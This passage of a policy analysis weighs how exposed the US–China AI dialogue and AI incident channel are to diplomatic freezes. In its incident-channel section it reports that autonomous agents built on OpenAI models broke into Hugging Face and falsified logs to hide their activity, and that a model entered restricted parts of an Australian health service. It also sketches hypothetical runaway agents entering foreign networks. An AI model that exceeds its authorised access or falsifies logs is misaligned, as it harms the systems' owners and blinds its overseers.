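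The overall percentage is therefore not very useful for forecasting, and the differences between subjects are more informative. None of the four shocks over trade and technology led to a freeze, while two of the four over Taiwan did, or three if the Colby talks count. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the earlier record, in which Taiwan was the most common cause of freezes.

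### Has Beijing found better weapons?

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, none of the shocks in the table has clearly frozen a standing channel. One possible reason is that Beijing now has a more effective form of pressure than suspending talks. In 2025 it used its dominance in rare earths to make Trump back down from higher tariffs, according to Newstream's *Čína vytáhla v obchodní válce s USA novou zbraň*. Beijing also got the controls on chip-design software lifted. It had won nothing comparable on arms sales or patrols through years of suspended military talks.

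Beijing has kept adding to these tools. On the day of the American business advisory, it announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots and their parts. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as tit-for-tat for American restrictions on robots earlier in the year. They cannot have been a reply to the advisory, which came out hours after they were announced.

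Trade measures also do Beijing more harm than refusing a meeting does. Shares in Unitree, one of China's largest robot makers, fell by as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement, and the company earns more than 40 percent of its revenue overseas. Beijing loses little by keeping an American admiral waiting. A government with both tools might reasonably use export controls when it needs results and freeze talks when it mainly wants to show anger.

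That is roughly what Beijing has done. It restricted metals and rare earths during disputes over chips and tariffs, but held up a Pentagon visit over the arms package of December 2025. Trade measures may not have replaced the freezing of talks, since Beijing also left economic talks alone in 2022. The trade disputes have become larger, and Beijing had good reason to keep talking during them anyway.

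### Do the leaders protect the talks?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Lower officials, including the naval officers who met in Shanghai and the trade officials who discussed farming, repeatedly present their meetings as carrying out what the two presidents agreed. A Chinese official who cancelled such a meeting without approval would appear to be defying Xi. The summit schedule also discourages freezes, because the next summit is always a few weeks away and either government can save a complaint for the leaders to discuss.

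Summits did not give this protection under Biden. Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, and within days Beijing refused the meeting between Austin and Dong. The nuclear consultations did not recover under Trump either. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told senators that China had refused to discuss reductions (Report, *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, but this is much less than regular talks between officials.

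Leaders may do more to prevent shocks than to protect talks from them. In March 2026 the second Taiwan arms package, worth about $14 billion, needed only Trump's approval before it could be announced. Newsmax's *Sources* (2026) quotes a source who told Reuters that "everything is done", and cites a New York Times report that the package was delayed to avoid upsetting Xi before Trump's visit. After the visit, Trump said he was holding the weapons "in abeyance" and called them a "very good negotiating chip". ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the package was still on hold at the end of September.

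The delayed Taiwan arms package is the best example so far of what American sceptics of engagement need to show, that Washington has held back a finished measure for the sake of a meeting. The example is imperfect because American officials were also checking whether they had enough weapons left for operations in Iran, according to UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*, and Trump seems to have wanted to trade the package for something. But Dennis Wilder, a former CIA expert on China, thought Beijing wanted to delay the announcement until after Xi's visit to Washington in September, and Beijing got that delay, whatever Trump's reasons.

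If the summits work in this way, the calm depends on Trump still seeing more value in holding the package than in approving it, and on him and Xi still wanting to meet. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027.

### Has anything touched Taiwan hard enough?

The delay of the $14 billion package supports the simpler explanation that Washington has done little over Taiwan since 2025 that would prompt a major freeze. No Speaker has repeated Pelosi's visit. Three of the four shocks in Trump's second term were about trade and technology, and Beijing has rarely stopped talks over those issues.

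The December 2025 arms package for Taiwan was larger than the sales that led to the freezes of 2008 and 2010, yet the MMCA meetings continued. The size of an offence over Taiwan therefore does not by itself determine Beijing's response. Beijing may have wanted to protect the summits planned for 2026, or may have thought that holding up Colby's visit gave it more influence over the next package. Zack Cooper expected Beijing to use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get that package delayed, divided or downgraded.

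If Cooper is right, Beijing has become more selective. An official who badly wants an invitation is an easier target than a working group. Refusing him does not interrupt any safety talks, and Beijing can present the refusal as a scheduling matter, as it could with Colby.

### What happened to Japan

China's treatment of Japan suggests that Beijing has not given up broad freezes. On 7 November 2025, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation threatening Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for using Japan's forces. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark. It advised Chinese citizens not to travel to Japan, postponed a culture ministers' meeting with Japan and South Korea, and ruled out a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and Takaichi at a summit in South Africa.

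Beijing froze contact with Japan, an American ally, within weeks of improving its relations with Washington at Busan. It also stopped imports of Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Beijing suspended the exchanges even though it had strong trade measures to use. Xi had met Takaichi in South Korea only a week before her remark, so contact between leaders did not protect the exchanges either.

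The comparison has limits, because Japan is less able than the United States to retaliate, and Beijing may be willing to treat a smaller power more harshly. Takaichi also spoke as head of government about using force, which is a more direct challenge than selling weapons. But her offence was a few sentences about Taiwan in parliament.

Together, the American cases and the freeze on Japan make the Taiwan explanation the most convincing of the three. Export controls help explain how Beijing fights over chips and tariffs, and the summits have probably prevented one large provocation. But neither gives much reason to think Beijing would keep talking after an offence like Pelosi's visit.

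Approval of the $14 billion arms package would test whether Beijing now prefers trade restrictions to suspending talks better than another round of tariffs would. If Beijing responded by cancelling the MMCA meetings planned for 2027, the lack of suspensions over the past two years would look like the result of delayed arms sales. If it restricted mineral exports but still sent its officers to the meetings, the case that it prefers trade restrictions would be much stronger.

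## How exposed the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel are

The two governments are known to have held only two rounds of official talks on AI, one under Biden and one under Trump, so a forecast has to rely mostly on what happened to other channels. Still, one warning from the AI talks themselves is that the first attempt lapsed after a single meeting, without either side announcing a freeze.

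### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi's promise at Woodside in 2023 led to a meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement.

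Two months later Beijing halted the nuclear consultations because of US arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not announce a halt to the AI talks. After Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, China's foreign ministry still listed a second round among the two countries' plans. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government seems to have explained why, so any explanation is a guess. The delegations had wanted to discuss different things, which may have made a second round less appealing. With an American election approaching, Beijing may also have seen little point in a dialogue that the next president could drop.

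In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the nuclear consultations between their officials were still frozen. They created no body to work out what the principle required.

More senior officials led the talks that began in September 2026. Asked on 7 September whether an AI dialogue would take place that month, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Phoenix's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应*, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for talks on trade and AI, which Bessent called successful (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the latest round of economic and trade consultations had included the "first dialogue" on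 AI under that mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so officials had in effect started again in a different ministry.

The presidents then endorsed the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel during Xi's state visit, though Trump did not sound eager to do much with them. Before the summit he said that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

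In November, Bessent set out a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned only risks and benefits, EconoTimes noted.

The governments had promised another round in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both had confirmed it for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants through the trade consultations. No other outlet appears to have reported that date. EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date, and a week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the round only as set for November. The 27th would also be an odd date for American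 officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving.

As of early December, there seems to be no public record that the round took place, or that either government postponed or cancelled it. If it was delayed, the cause might be the tariff plan that Washington announced on 25 November or an ordinary scheduling problem. The governments may also have counted the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

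Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI came out of that meeting on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has answered that or explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

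Like the 2024 nuclear statement, the Shenzhen understanding involves no meetings, so an angry government has nothing to suspend. That makes it durable but not very useful, because if one side suspected the other of breaking it, officials would need another channel to ask.

### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that Bessent focused on the incident channel at the pre-summit talks, and that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is generous because the telephone had operators, while the published terms of the AI incident channel omit who will staff it, which incidents a government must report, and what either side should do after an alert.

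Models from OpenAI, an American company, had already been involved in two incidents of the kind the channel might handle. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs (VOA). In June one of OpenAI's models had entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Neither victim was Chinese, but similar agents could accidentally enter a Chinese government system too.

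Whether these two incidents would require an alert depends on the threshold, which American specialists disagree about. Paul Triolo, who works on technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both the Hugging Face and the Australian intrusions would have qualified if the victim had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Australian intrusion would probably not count. Washington originally proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but each government could interpret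 that threshold in almost any way.

A low threshold for alerts would produce many about minor events, and each would require a government to admit that a company under its jurisdiction had broken into the other country's computers. A high threshold would avoid that embarrassment, but the two sides would then first use the channel during a disaster, with staff who had never exchanged a routine message.

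Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The incident channel suits accidents much better, because a government that had ordered an attack would not report it. For deliberate attacks, the channel would help mainly when criminals or another third party were responsible, or when one government wanted to ask the other for a denial.

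Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about. Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably dedicated technical staff. Companies can themselves be slow to discover their role in an incident. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Before then, Washington could not have learned this from OpenAI and told Beijing, even with a working channel.

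The recipient of an alert has to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert that gives the agent's origin, the addresses it used and a way to shut it out would be easier to believe than an assurance, because Chinese engineers could check it against their own logs. They would also learn something about how an American laboratory runs its systems. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Beijing published the first American warning to embarrass Washington, Washington might never send another.

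### Inside the trade consultations

The AI dialogue is part of the economic and trade consultations, which Beijing did not suspend even after Pelosi's visit. Bessent and He Lifeng will have reasons to meet whatever happens on AI, and a worse tariff dispute would give them more reasons. He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesman, responded to the tariff plan of November 2026 by asking Washington to return to "dialogue and consultations" (Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*).

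However, this protects the meetings between Bessent and He more than it protects discussion of AI. If the trade truce expired on 10 January 2027 without a replacement, they would probably talk more often, but about tariffs and rare earths. Officials could leave AI off the agenda without suspending anything, and outsiders might not notice for months. The AI dialogue could end as the Geneva talks did, or as the cyber dialogue of Trump's first term did after one round.

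Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions. China's commerce ministry says that American limits on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad aim to suppress its AI industry (The Business Times). Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva too, but to diplomats who did not negotiate trade deals. Now the same negotiators handle both the complaint and the safety talks, which makes it easier for Beijing to ask for chips in return for cooperation on testing. Washington could offer talks on testing instead of the chips Beijing wants. Either way, AI safety would depend on a bargain about something else, and this could happen without a crisis over Taiwan.

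Beijing did not publicly retaliate in the first weeks after the new chip limits. It extended its pause on a ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that China was "having some patience" and still had many options, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi also has a domestic reason for restraint, according to the article, because he faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington until then. Although Zhou was talking about trade retaliation, a government that is postponing its retaliation over chips is unlikely to begin it by cancelling talks on AI risk.

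The Miami summit on 14 and 15 December gives the presidents a chance to extend the truce before it expires. They also extended it in the September package that created the AI channels. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists AI communication among the results, alongside tariff cuts, flights and a deal on American coal. Both governments can therefore present the AI talks as part of a general improvement in relations, which helps the talks as long as that improvement lasts.

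A tariff dispute in January would be more likely to delay the AI dialogue than to end it. Neither government has said whether the incident channel will operate through the trade consultations, so its exposure to such a dispute is unclear. Trade negotiators meet only every few weeks or months, but a warning about an AI agent out of control in a power company's network would have to reach someone at any hour, and that person should probably not work for the US Treasury.

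### How the new channels compare with those that lasted

The two things that most helped earlier channels last were equal value to both sides and distance from sovereignty disputes. The entries below are judgements, and several would change if the governments published more.

| Feature | AI dialogue | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value to both sides | Doubtful, since Washington stresses testing and Beijing wants chips | Possible, since either country's models could cause an accident |
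| Low publicity | No, because the presidents announced it | The channel is public, but alerts could stay private |
| Led by professionals | No, a treasury secretary and a vice premier lead it | Unknown |
| Written duty to meet or answer | None published beyond a round in November | None published |
| Clear of sovereignty disputes | Mostly, though chips and hacking come close | Not when an agent enters a government or military system |

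The AI dialogue is more like the nuclear consultations of 2023 than the US–Soviet naval reviews. It is prominent and political, and Washington wants to discuss more topics than Beijing does. Its main advantage over the nuclear consultations is that Beijing has not had to disclose weapons secrets to take part. Comparing how the two countries test commercial models before release would reveal much less than discussing the size of an arsenal.

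The incident channel could still come to resemble the naval reviews, with engineers from the two countries going through recent AI incidents as the naval officers went through encounters at sea. Specialists told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to make the next round a success. But while a navy can discipline a reckless captain, American officials reviewing an AI incident would have to pass the lesson on to a company and hope it acts on it, or legislate.

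Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two governments can achieve at present. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side suspects that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down or learn its methods. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

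Some prominent Chinese experts also favour talks on AI risk. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, helped lead unofficial talks with Brookings on military AI from 2019, years before the governments met in Geneva. Hu Bo's argument about political atmosphere gives less reason for optimism about any technical channel. The foreign ministry has tied the dialogue to the state of relations more directly. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo Jiakun calls it integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The wording is friendly, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspend the dialogue if it later decides that Washington has not been respectful.

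### Three cases

The table gives a judgement for each of three possible shocks. The suspension lengths come from earlier freezes and assume that the presidents keep meeting occasionally.

| Shock | Freeze most likely to follow | By whom | For how long | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters a Chinese system by accident, and Washington reports it | None, or a postponed round of the AI dialogue | Beijing | Weeks | Low, because no earlier case is close |
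| Washington blames Beijing for an AI-driven intrusion and indicts officers | The AI dialogue | Beijing | Six to eighteen months | Moderate |
| A Taiwan crisis with no link to AI | Military talks, and perhaps the AI dialogue | Beijing, or Washington if China uses force | Five months to two years for military talks, three to fifteen months for AI | Fairly high for military talks, low for AI |

#### An agent gets loose and Washington says so

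An AI agent being tested at an American laboratory could get onto the internet and enter the network of a Chinese logistics company. The laboratory might notice after several days and tell the US government, which would send Beijing an alert with the technical details.

Beijing would have good reasons to accept the message. The United States would not be asking China to make American operations safer, as it does in a call about a reconnaissance flight, and the message would contain information that Chinese engineers needed. A freeze would cut China off from the people who knew how the agent worked. Beijing would more likely protest, demand an explanation and perhaps compensation, and point out publicly that Americans had been accusing China of hacking for years.

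Chinese officials would find the explanation harder to believe than the technical details. They could doubt that an agent had gone rogue as much as Americans doubted that the balloon had strayed, since the claim would be a very convenient excuse for a spy agency. An alert would support the American account if it arrived before the Chinese found the intrusion, but a later one would look like damage control.

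The chance that Beijing would freeze a standing channel over such an incident seems low, perhaps one in five. It would rise steeply if the agent entered a military network or if people died. The nearest precedent would then be the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After an accident of that size, Beijing would probably suspend military talks with Washington as well as the next round on AI.

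Nobody knows how either government would treat a voluntary report, because neither is known to have made one about an AI system. A bad reception might discourage later reports even if neither government suspended the channel. If Chinese officials used an American alert mainly for propaganda, American officials would have a strong argument against reporting the next incident.

#### Washington indicts Chinese officers

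Suppose the Justice Department charges several PLA officers with using AI agents to break into American companies. This would closely resemble the 2014 indictment, after which Beijing suspended the cyber working group within hours. The AI dialogue would be the obvious target for suspension, because Chinese officials would otherwise have to discuss AI risks with a government that was trying to arrest their colleagues for AI-driven hacking.

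Criminal charges would probably threaten the two channels more than public accusations would. In November 2026 Bessent said publicly that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times), and by early December Beijing had not announced a halt to anything in response. Beijing can also tolerate some indictments. Chinese officials attended the 2024 Geneva meeting seven weeks after the APT31 hackers were charged. But those charges were not about AI, so attending did not mean discussing the alleged crime.

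The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which would affect how Beijing froze it. In 2014 Beijing could suspend a separate working group led by a foreign ministry official. To suspend the AI dialogue, Vice Premier He Lifeng would have to stop discussing AI while still negotiating the other items with the same American. That is possible, but it would be easier for him not to agree a date for the AI talks. Beijing could tell reporters that the atmosphere was wrong and continue the trade talks.

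A freeze of this kind seems about two-thirds likely. After the 2014 indictment, a new agreement took sixteen months and a state visit. The presidents met far more often in 2026, so a summit could bring the AI dialogue back within half a year, probably without Washington dropping the charges. If the summits had stopped by then, eighteen months would be a better guess.

The incident channel would be most valuable during these months, since a second intrusion could be another attack or an unrelated accident. Beijing might still accept warnings through the channel, because doing so requires no public meeting, but Washington might hesitate to send them. American prosecutors would not want to reveal how they had traced the first intrusion, and Congress might object to sharing technical information with a government the Justice Department had just accused.

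#### A crisis over Taiwan

Beijing would almost certainly suspend some military talks with Washington after another visit to Taiwan like Pelosi's, most likely the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT). An arms sale would probably have a smaller effect, since Beijing kept its standing channels open even after the record package of December 2025.

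Shattuck's "immense risk of suspension" for the AI talks therefore seems too strong for arms sales but reasonable for a repeat of the August 2022 visit. After that visit, Beijing suspended climate talks, which dealt with a global danger, but spared the economic ones. The AI dialogue shares features with both, so the chance of a freeze after a similar visit is roughly even. If Beijing treated AI like climate, the talks could resume in about three months with no visible concession. If it treated AI like drugs, the talks could take over a year to resume, and Beijing could want something in return.

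Beijing could also answer the criticism that suspending AI talks endangers other countries, much as it did over climate in 2022. Guo says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so China could stop talking to Washington and still claim to be cooperating. American officials would find it hard to reply, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan).

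If China blockaded or attacked Taiwan, Washington might be the side that suspended talks. It suspended its cyber dialogue with Russia over Ukraine, and few members of Congress would defend a friendly exchange about testing methods while Chinese ships surrounded the island. The administration would have more reason to keep the incident channel open, because Chinese officers who found an American AI agent inside a port's computers during a blockade would naturally assume that the US military had sent it.

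Sisson thinks the leaders of both countries should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An untested AI line would probably not achieve this during a Taiwan crisis, because Beijing has a history of leaving calls unanswered at such times. Embassies would be more reliable for a simple warning, as they were during the balloon episode.

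### Who loses more from silence

Beijing would gain leverage from freezing an AI channel if the United States needed the channel more than China did. In 2022 Beijing could suspend drug talks with little harm to itself because fentanyl was killing mainly Americans. It isn't obvious that AI accidents would harm one country so much more than the other.

American companies have the most capable models, and the known intrusions by runaway agents in 2026 involved American ones. For now, the most likely international accident is therefore an American agent in another country's network. If the network is Chinese, an official who refused the American alert would hurt his own side first, because his engineers would have to work out what had happened to the damaged system without the facts the Americans have. The United States would also lose a chance to convince China that the intrusion was not an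 attack before China retaliated.

The positions would be reversed if a Chinese company's agent escaped control in the United States. Washington would need the facts from Beijing, and Chinese officials would have to decide how quickly to share them, as they did over the balloon. This could happen soon, because Chinese models are close enough in capability to American ones. Each government therefore has a reason to keep the other in the habit of reporting incidents, and the value of doing so is about as close to equal for the two countries as it is likely to get.

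The AI dialogue gives Beijing only a little more leverage. Bessent plainly wants it, and the administration has advertised it and would be embarrassed to lose it. Trump's remark about leaving AI where it is suggests he wants it less, and Kratsios's warning suggests that others in the White House would not mind losing it. If Beijing suspended the talks, it would lose the chance to influence American testing practices and a forum in which Washington treats it as an equal, though neither loss is urgent. A freeze would therefore work as a protest but would be a weak way to extract a concession on Taiwan or chips.

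A government may stay silent on the incident channel for reasons unrelated to leverage. If one of its companies has just caused an accident abroad, it will be tempted to wait until it knows more, or to hope that the victim does not notice. Chinese officials would probably wait for the leadership's permission, and American officials for legal advice. The published terms set no deadline for either. The channel is therefore most likely to fail because the responsible government never sends a warning, and no one outside that government would know about the failure.
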